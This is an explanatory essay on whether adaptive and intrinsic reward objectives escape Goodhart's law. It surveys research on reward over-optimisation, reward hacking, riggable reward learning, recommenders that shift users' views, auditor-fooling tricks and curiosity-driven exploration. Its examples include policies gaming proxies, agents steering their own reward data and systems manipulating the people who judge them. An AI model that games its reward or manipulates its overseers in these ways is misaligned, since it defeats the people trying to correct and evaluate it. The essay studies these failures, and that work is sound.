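# Do adaptive and intrinsic training objectives escape Goodhart's law or only move it to a new proxy?

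## Proxies, over-optimisation and training objectives that adapt

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a language model on competition mathematics without using the correct answers. They rewarded each answer that matched the model's most common answer to that problem. Accuracy on unseen problems roughly doubled at first, but it collapsed with more training, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every problem.

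This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's writing on British monetary policy in 1975. It matters for machine learning because most training optimises a number that stands in for what the designers want. One response is to stop using a fixed number. Some methods adjust their own reward during training, and others compute it from the learner itself, for example from its confidence or from how new a situation is to it. Researchers still disagree about whether such methods escape Goodhart's law or only replace one exploitable number with another.

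### Reward, proxy and true objective

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model or agent being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. A language model's outputs are pieces of text. The policy produces several outputs, a *reward* function gives each one a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs with above-average reward more likely. This process repeats, often thousands of times. The designers' goals affect it only through the reward.

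The *true objective* is what the designers want, such as correct answers, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they reward instead. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of exam marks, which normally track a student's understanding. A strong enough incentive to get high marks makes cheating attractive, and cheating raises marks without improving understanding. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a higher proxy score stops improving the true objective and starts to harm it.

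Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so picking the top scorer does no harm. In small simulated worlds such as grid mazes, Karwowski and colleagues paired true rewards with proxies that resembled them to varying degrees. Optimising the proxy made true performance rise and then drop in 19.3% of their experiments.

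Their explanation for the drop is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function corresponds to a direction. Inside the solid, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two reward directions is under 90 degrees. But once training reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and a move that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

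### Measuring the damage with a gold reward model

Detecting over-optimisation requires both a proxy score and a true score, and the true score is usually more expensive to obtain. In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, because asking people again at every step would cost far too much.

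In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgement by replacing people with a *gold reward model* of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against a proxy and separately scored the same outputs with the gold model. Because the gold model's scores define the truth in this setup, the gap between proxy and truth can be measured directly.

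They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They used *KL divergence* as a common axis for both methods. It measures, in nats, how far an output distribution has moved from a reference distribution, here the starting policy's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

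Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero. The gold reward R then followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The values of a and b are fitted separately for each method and each reward model. Roughly, a determines how fast the true reward rises, and b determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

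Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The best of 6 answers has a gold reward of about 0.75, the best of about 150 reaches 1, and the best of 22,000 falls back to 0.75. Going from 6 answers to 22,000 takes thousands of times more samples and raises the proxy score, but the chosen answer is no better. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

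The best-of-n curve is unusually well supported because Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so their curves peaked later and higher. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI put the turning point for reinforcement learning at around 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation.

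The policies in those experiments came from the GPT-3 family, so the fits are not a reliable guide to when to stop training a current model. But the same rise and fall has also appeared in a more recent model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker language model to grade each answer against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so the size of the gap means little, but a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

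Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move. The smaller of the two sets the limit. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the KL budget worth using and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. For their smallest proxies, the data could not separate the square root of log M from log M itself, but both fitted far better than any faster-growing function.

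### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the term "Goodhart's law" covers, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the noise in it. The top scorer in one exam is probably good and probably also had a lucky day, so expect a lower mark next time.
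- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that works well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limit.
- **Causal:** acting on the proxy, or on something connected to it, changes the link between proxy and goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will pay, until someone builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.
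- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. In the (possibly apocryphal) colonial Indian story, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

The curves above reflect at least two of these kinds of failure. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. With regressional error alone, the gold reward would therefore keep rising, so something else must cause the observed fall. Gao and colleagues expected extremal failure to be the main cause. They interpreted b largely as a measure of it, but their experiment did not test this separately. In their simplified model, retraining the reward model on fresh labels would reduce the part of the error that b captures but not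 the regressional part. They set adversarial failure aside because they judged their models too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

### Changing, self-generated, informed

People arguing about adaptive training often confuse three properties of a reward. First, the reward may change over time. In an *adaptive objective*, a fixed update rule alters the reward, or the selection of tasks, during training. Second, the reward may come from the learner. An *intrinsic reward* is computed from the learner's own states, predictions or outputs, without an outside judgement of success. Third, the reward may incorporate new outside information about the true objective during training. A reward can have almost any combination of these properties.

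| Reward | Changes during training | Comes from the learner | New outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained once on human preferences | no | no | no |
| Rubric with a random part switched off at each step | yes | no | no |
| Agreement with stored majority answers of the starting model | no | yes | no |
| Agreement with the current model's majority answer | yes | yes | no |
| Reward model retrained on people's judgements of the latest outputs | yes | no | yes |
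| Known answers that arrive with each new problem | no | no | yes |

The two rows on majority answers come from a real comparison. Shafayat and colleagues also computed the majority answers once, from the starting model, and trained against that stored list. Such answers are called *pseudo-labels* because the model produced them and the training treats them as correct. Training stayed stable and did about as well as the version with updated labels had done at its best. The model produced both sets of labels, so the updating caused the damage here. When the labels follow the model, a model that answers "7" to everything earns full marks, because "7" becomes the majority answer to every problem. Against a stored list, the same model would be marked wrong on most problems.

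Much depends on whether the reward brings in information from outside the model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards that use no human labels. When the reward was computed only from the model's own confidence or votes, performance rose and then fell under every method they tried, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse. They theorise that all such rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution, making the answers it already preferred more probable. This helps where the model's confidence matches correctness and hurts where it doesn't. He, Zuo and colleagues saw no such collapse in their tests of rewards that draw on something outside the model, but they call that evidence preliminary.

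The scaling result of Aouad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their upper bound on the gain from M comparisons holds for any method of using those comparisons, so within their model, recomputing the reward from the same data cannot raise it. However, the proof assumes a starting policy that has no information about which answers are good, and a pretrained language model already has a lot. Such a model can therefore still improve for a while on its own signals, as the self-agreement run did. The theory also does not yet cover comparisons chosen adaptively during training.

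### Verifiable answers and where they run out

The cleanest source of outside information is a problem with a checkable answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model works through a mathematics problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution and checks the result. Each is a *grounded check*, a test of success whose result does not depend on the model's own judgement. Even this reward is a proxy if the designers want sound reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that some models quickly reached full training reward with correct answers that their reasoning did not support.

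Using known answers for everything is difficult, partly because of how the training algorithm works. It compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem, and if all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. Rahman and colleagues therefore drew 16 answers per problem and kept only the problems that the model solved at least once but not every time. As a model improves, easy problems drop out and harder ones have to replace them. The answers to these harder problems take people the most work to establish, and He and colleagues expect reliable answers to become increasingly infeasible to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields.

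The shortage affects some models more than others. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, one small model with heavy mathematical pretraining gained about 30 percentage points on a standard mathematics test from eight training problems, and at that stage 2,048 problems would have helped it little more. A general-purpose model from another family gained about 11 points from eight problems before its training reward levelled off. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which suggests that labels matter most in fields where a model starts with little knowledge. In those fields, the model's own confidence and votes are also the least trustworthy substitutes for labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

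## The argument that an adaptive objective is only another proxy

When designers see a policy exploiting a reward, they can change the reward by hand. An adaptive objective automates that step. Its update rule relies on some measurable signal to determine each change, and a sceptic will object that this signal is another proxy. The general form of this objection, the *relocation claim*, is that adapting an objective only moves the exploitation of proxies to the update rule, without reducing it.

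### The premises and where they can fail

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward has parameters. At training step t, an output x earns R(x; θₜ), where θₜ stands for everything about the reward that can change, such as weights, labels or a list of criteria.
2. A fixed rule U updates the parameters from data: θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ).
3. The policy affects the data Dₜ.
4. Training selects the policy for whatever the rule rewards over the whole run.

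If all four hold, the starting parameters and the rule together form one fixed objective, which scores whole training runs instead of single outputs. This objective is measurable and differs from the true one, so it is a proxy, and enough optimisation will exploit it. In training on the current majority answer, for example, θₜ is the list of majority answers, U recounts the votes, and Dₜ consists of the model's own answers. The model can exploit the recount by answering "7" to every question.

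The premise that the reward has parameters is hard to deny, because one can describe any reward that way. The premise matters only when changing θ changes which outputs score higher.

The rule is no longer fixed when people rewrite it. A sceptic can reply that people's habits of rewriting are also a rule, but that uses the word "rule" very loosely, because people may know things about the true objective that are not in the data.

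The policy cannot affect data that come from an independent source, such as a list of known answers. Training also may not select for reward over the whole run. An ordinary training step makes outputs that score well under θₜ more likely, but gives them no credit for their effect on θₜ₊₁.

Even if every premise holds, the argument still has to get from "this is a proxy" to "optimisation will exploit it".

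### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when improving a proxy could make the true reward worse. Suppose J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions. The pair of functions is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some two policies π and π′ in the set in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same expected total reward. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

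Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where one can change a policy slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards that are not hackable must be equivalent. A safe proxy must therefore either rank all policies equally, which makes it useless, or rank them exactly as the true reward does.

This is because, unless the two rewards point in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to explain over-optimisation.

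Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. In one case, the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen. If the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is safe because no set beats another on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward. This changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.6 on both rewards, while a policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The worse policy scores higher on the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

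Looking only at good policies does not help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies that score within a small margin of the best. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy is always safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in that proof by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. It also extends the negative result to agents that plan inside a learned model of the world. Such an agent may prefer a plan that works better in its model but worse in reality than another plan. For these agents, even a finite set of policies carries no guarantee of a safe, non-trivial substitute.

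The theorem also applies to an adaptive reward R(x; θ), as long as θ takes finitely many values and the objective is a discounted sum of rewards over the run. This is because treating θ as part of the state of the world makes R(x; θ) a fixed reward on a larger set of states.

But hackability is a weak property. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the two policies that show it differ only slightly, or if training would never come near either policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, though Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking.

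In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when optimising a proxy does actual harm. He starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has many features, resources are limited, and the proxy tracks only some of the features. Optimising the proxy to its limit drives every ignored feature to its minimum, because any resources left there could go to the features that the proxy tracks. Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimisation ends with no beauty and a happiness of about 4.25, so the true value falls if it started at 6 (x = y = 3) but rises if it started at 4 (x = y = 2).

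Neth rejects the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to predict harm, partly because it excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. His alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and that every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this holds, fully optimising a fixed proxy leads to a state worse than the starting one, but the condition does not determine how soon the harm occurs. For the relocation claim, showing that the rule is also a proxy therefore does not establish whether training against it does harm, how much, or after how many steps.

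### Learning processes that the agent can steer

A policy can affect the data behind its reward without corrupting the reward. Asking a question affects the data, for instance, and that may be exactly what the designers want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence for an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. In their framework, a learning process assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, given the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. They define two properties:

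- A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over the possible outcomes of learning, is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point on.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history merely supplies evidence about those facts. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where h is the history and the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

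Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives a reward of 1. If the child is certain that the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing a parent means choosing the reward, and the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the expected reward is the same even mixture whichever parent the child asks. This process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree no fact determines which answer is right.

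Unriggable processes can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process remains unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

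A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child one point under either career, a child who knows both answers in advance still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 that comes from asking the father, even though asking her is the worse action under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy accept a guaranteed loss under every one of them.

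They also trained agents in a small grid world with the same two careers. An agent that asked neither parent kept an even mixture of the two rewards. In one run, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent learned to avoid them and go straight for the money. This earned 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the correct reward.

They propose defining the reward as whatever the learning process would have produced under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write in the envelope itself, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there. A stored list of the starting model's majority answers works similarly, since later training cannot alter it. The policy cannot influence such a reward, but the reward can still be wrong,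 and the stored list is wrong wherever the starting model's majority answer was.

If people can rewrite the rule, the premise that it is fixed no longer holds, but the policy gains something new to influence. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Whether training looks beyond the next update

Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how its learning process works and plans accordingly. Most training algorithms do not plan this way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether simple learners would still come to change their own future data. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour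 more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner that performs the behaviour *pursues* the incentive.

In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The designers want a short-sighted agent, one that considers only the current reward, so the agent passes if it defects. Ordinary short-sighted learners defected almost every time.

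Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of performance but added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners now often cooperated, and did so more when the population was larger and the replacements more frequent. This happened because learners whose past cooperation was now paying off scored better and got copied, not because any individual learner had become far-sighted. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about proxies in general, that keeping the high scorers can be enough to concentrate a policy on the proxy's mistakes, even if nothing in the system represents those mistakes.

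Some learners failed without an outer loop. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the experimenters had set it to ignore future rewards. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to get good rewards when it cooperates, and the algorithm credits the current move with the reward that the previous move produced.

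A simulated news recommender showed a similar effect. The version with an outer loop became accurate faster, and also changed its readers' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed them more than the ordinary version did only once accuracy exceeded 60%, so testing weak learners would not have revealed this difference. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment removed most of the problem in the simple tests, but did not work in the recommender.

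Whether training selects for reward over the whole run therefore depends on the training set-up. A single run of ordinary training steps may not select for this, but a team that launches many runs and keeps the ones with the highest self-assigned reward has added an outer loop that does.

The claim that an adaptive objective only moves Goodhart's law to a new proxy can also hold without this premise. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, each step only raised agreement with the current majority, and accuracy still collapsed. A rule and a policy that each adapt to the other can reach a bad outcome without any selection for long-term reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists such co-adaptation of evaluator and policy as one of three processes behind reward hacking.

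### When people supply the updates

Human judgement seems like the natural source of outside corrections. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the system can change the people who judge it. In the paper's model, θ is a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions affect both θ and the outside world. If the person judges each moment by their views at that moment, the system's total reward is the sum of R(x; θₜ) over time. This is the same whole-run objective as in the relocation argument, with a person in place of the update rule.

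They say a policy *influences the reward* if it changes the probabilities of the person's future states of mind, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the reward.

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it changes him, and he values each later one at 100 points. If the horizon is longer than two steps, the optimal policy is always to show him conspiracy theories. Their theorem generalises this example under rather narrow conditions: a finite world with two possible reward functions, no randomness in its transitions, and a one-way switch from one reward function to the other that only the system can trigger. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the switch than any policy can earn without it, the objective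 creates an incentive to trigger the switch over a long enough horizon.

Shortening the horizon removes some incentives and creates others. A recommender optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would account for the loss of trust that follows. Fixing the objective to a person's initial preferences is also risky. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy keeps him believing them. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because he will sincerely report the same ones each time. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such settings and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal policy.

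### A toy audit

As an example that combines the premises, suppose a policy can choose among three behaviours. Honest behaviour has a true value of 1 and a score of 1, trick A has a true value of 0 and a score of 3, and trick B has a true value of 0 and a score of 2. In each round, the policy picks the behaviour with the highest current score, and an outside audit then replaces that score with the behaviour's true value.

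| Round | Score of trick A | Score of trick B | Score of honesty | Choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | trick A | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | trick B | 0 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | 0 | 1 | honesty | 1 |

The policy tries both tricks and settles on honesty. If the correction instead comes from the policy's own score, the rule replaces trick A's score of 3 with 3 after the first round, and the policy stays with trick A permanently. Both versions have an adaptive objective with a fixed update rule, and in both the policy's choices determine which data the rule receives. The first three premises of the relocation argument therefore hold in both versions, but only the second keeps failing.

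With the outside audit, if there are K tricks and each falls short of honesty by at most L, the policy loses at most K × L in true value however long training runs. Here that is 2 × 1 = 2. The bound assumes that the initial score does not underrate honesty. If honesty had started with a score of −1, the policy would have stayed with a trick at 0 after both corrections and never tried honesty. An audit of chosen behaviour corrects only overestimates, so a policy also needs some reason to try options with low scores.

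### Three conditions for a real bound

The bound depends on outside information, on exploits running out faster than new ones appear, and on an audit that the policy cannot influence. Changing the toy model shows why each condition matters.

Suppose a rule receives only the scores 3, 2 and 1. These scores could be the same whether the behaviour scoring 3 was honest or dishonest, so the rule would respond the same way in both cases and could not be right in both. A self-computed correction can use information already in the model, but it cannot distinguish the two cases. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a practical version of this problem, in which a judge not tied to real outcomes can learn to reward fluency, and the rate at which it passes failed attempts measures how far it has drifted.

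How well an adaptive proxy works also depends on how much outside information is available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an adaptive proxy can reach the true optimum if it always tracks the features to which true value is most and least sensitive and everything else stays constant. Neth objects that working out those sensitivities requires measuring true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He also considers a weaker requirement, knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, which is enough to stop when they get worse and build a new proxy but doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Even the direction of change can be hard to know when harm arrives late or has several causes.

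The supply of tricks determines how long the corrections take. If there are ten tricks, an audit removes one each round, and the policy discovers a new one every second round, the stock shrinks by half a trick per round and runs out after 20 rounds. If the policy discovers one every round, the stock never shrinks, and the policy uses a trick in every round even though every audit is correct. A language model can produce so many different outputs that correcting them one at a time would be hopeless, so the tricks can realistically run out only if correcting one also lowers the scores of similar ones. Infrequent audits are less of a problem. If the audit checks a random tenth of the rounds, the two original tricks last 20 rounds on average instead of 2, and the policy still becomes honest.

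The last case adds trick C, which is worth 0 but scores 1.5 and convinces the auditor that it is worth 1.5. The policy tries A, then B, and then stays with C. Further audits change nothing because each one confirms C's score, so auditing has removed only the tricks it could detect. Bob's case has the same form, since his later judgements confirm what the system did to him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a harder version, in which a highly capable system has to learn its goals from people who are much less capable and easy to manipulate. Checking against a list of known answers fixed in advance avoids this problem, as long as the policy cannot alter the list or the checking program.

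### When moving the problem still helps

A defender of adaptive objectives can accept that exploitation moves to a new proxy but argue that it does less harm there. Suppose a behaviour can convince the auditor only if it completes most of the real task, so that trick C is worth 0.8. The policy still ends up exploiting a proxy, but it loses 0.2 per round instead of 1. If trick C were worth −5, the move would have made things worse. The argument's premises are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the move reduces the harm or increases it.

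The new proxy may be harder to exploit simply because it is optimised less. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) locates reward hacking in the evaluator and measures optimisation pressure separately, by how aggressively the system searches against that evaluator. On this account, a rule can have serious flaws that a short or weak search never finds. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest caution, since larger populations and more frequent selection brought out incentives that had stayed hidden from ordinary learners.

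The new proxy may also fail more mildly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a method that trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward. The policy then gains little reward from a trick that works under only one of them. Neth's reservation about using several proxies also applies to this method, because the policy can still sacrifice something that matters if none of the proxies measures it. How mild the failure is also depends on how often a proxy makes very large errors, because strong optimisation selects for them.

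Experiments can test whether an adaptive reward only moves the exploitation to a new proxy. Two copies of a model are trained equally far from the starting point, one with a fixed reward and one with an adaptive reward, and both are scored on a measure that neither reward used. If adaptation only moves the exploitation, the copy trained with the adaptive reward should score no better than the other.

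## Novelty as a reward in exploring agents

Exploring agents offer a fairly clean test of the claim that adaptive and intrinsic objectives only move Goodhart's law to a new proxy. Researchers can leave a video game's score out of training and still use it to judge the result. The rewards are also simple. An agent earns a bonus for reaching a situation that is new to it, and the bonus shrinks as the situation becomes familiar, so the reward is both adaptive and intrinsic.

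Researchers use novelty bonuses because many tasks give a reward too rarely for an agent to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of traps, keys and locked doors, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for an excellent player, and random button presses almost never produce the sequence needed to reach one. A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The reward at step t becomes eₜ + βiₜ, where eₜ is the task reward, iₜ is the bonus and β is its weight. Designers usually value novelty only as a proxy for getting closer to places where the agent might find a task reward.

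### Counts and prediction errors

The simplest measure of novelty is a count of visits. A common bonus for visiting state s is 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited s, including the current visit. The first visit earns 1, the 100th earns 0.1 and the 10,000th earns 0.01. Where states recur, the bonus fades by itself, and even a small task reward eventually outweighs it.

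In the terms of the relocation argument, the changing parameters are the visit counts, and the update rule adds one to a state's count at each visit. The agent's behaviour determines all the data, but the agent cannot make a familiar state unfamiliar again, so no single state can keep earning a high bonus. The agent can still keep earning high bonuses if it has a supply of states that never recur.

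When an agent sees a game as images, the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be 1. One solution is a *pseudo-count*, which estimates how often the agent has seen similar states. Another is to train a network to predict what the agent will see next and use its prediction error as the bonus. The network learns from the agent's experience, so its errors shrink in familiar situations.

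In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score, yet they scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network represented the screen. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because designers guide players through a game by showing them new things. Dying also sends the agent back to the opening, which it can already predict well, so rewarding prediction error indirectly rewards survival.

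Agents sometimes pursued the bonus without raising their score. In Pong, rallies kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces instead of points. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. So how well novelty works as a proxy depends heavily on the environment.

### The noisy television

In a well-known thought experiment, prediction error is a very bad proxy. Google's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the environment as a maze containing a television with a limited number of channels. The agent holds the remote control, and each press switches to a random channel.

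Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their games, so they built the maze. It had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

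The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. According to Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, the agent found the television and started flipping through channels. Learning slowed drastically under both screen representations the researchers tested. They published the effect as learning curves, without a summary number. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The television therefore removed much of the bonus's benefit, but agents without a bonus had never reached the goal in the original maze.

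The television keeps giving the agent a bonus because its next channel stays unpredictable however much the network learns. Suppose the bonus is the *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what happened next. Even with a perfect network, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome. With 50 equally likely channels, this is log 50, or about 3.9 nats per press, for as long as training lasts. In a corridor whose next view is certain, the bonus eventually falls to zero. The maze experiment used squared error instead, which has a similar floor, equal to the variance of what comes next.

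A count bonus would instead shrink as the agent kept changing channels. After 5,000 presses, the agent has seen each of the 50 channels about 100 times, so the bonus for a channel is about 0.1. After 500,000 presses, it is about 0.01. But if the television shows random static, no picture ever recurs exactly, so a bonus based on exact counts stays at its full value.

In this example, adaptation makes the exploit relatively more attractive. The network's training data are genuine and its updates work as intended, so the bonus fades everywhere that the agent can learn to predict. The television then offers the largest bonus left in the maze. Burda and colleagues point out that even a predictable environment causes the same problem if the network is too weak to learn it or lacks the information it needs.

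### Random network distillation and later repairs

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from the same year, changed what the network has to predict. A *target* network, whose weights are random and never change, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the *predictor*, is given the same screen and learns to output the same numbers, and its error is the bonus. The target always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the predictor can in principle match it. With a 50-channel television, the predictor can learn the numbers for all 50 channels, and the bonus fades.

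To test this, Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation (RND) with a version that differed only in predicting the target's numbers for the *next* screen. Every agent's training reward included the game score. The table gives final average scores in four of their six games.

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
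| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Near a doorway, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through, so the doorway kept producing prediction errors, like a television. The agent scored far below one with no bonus, which is stronger evidence of harm than the maze result.

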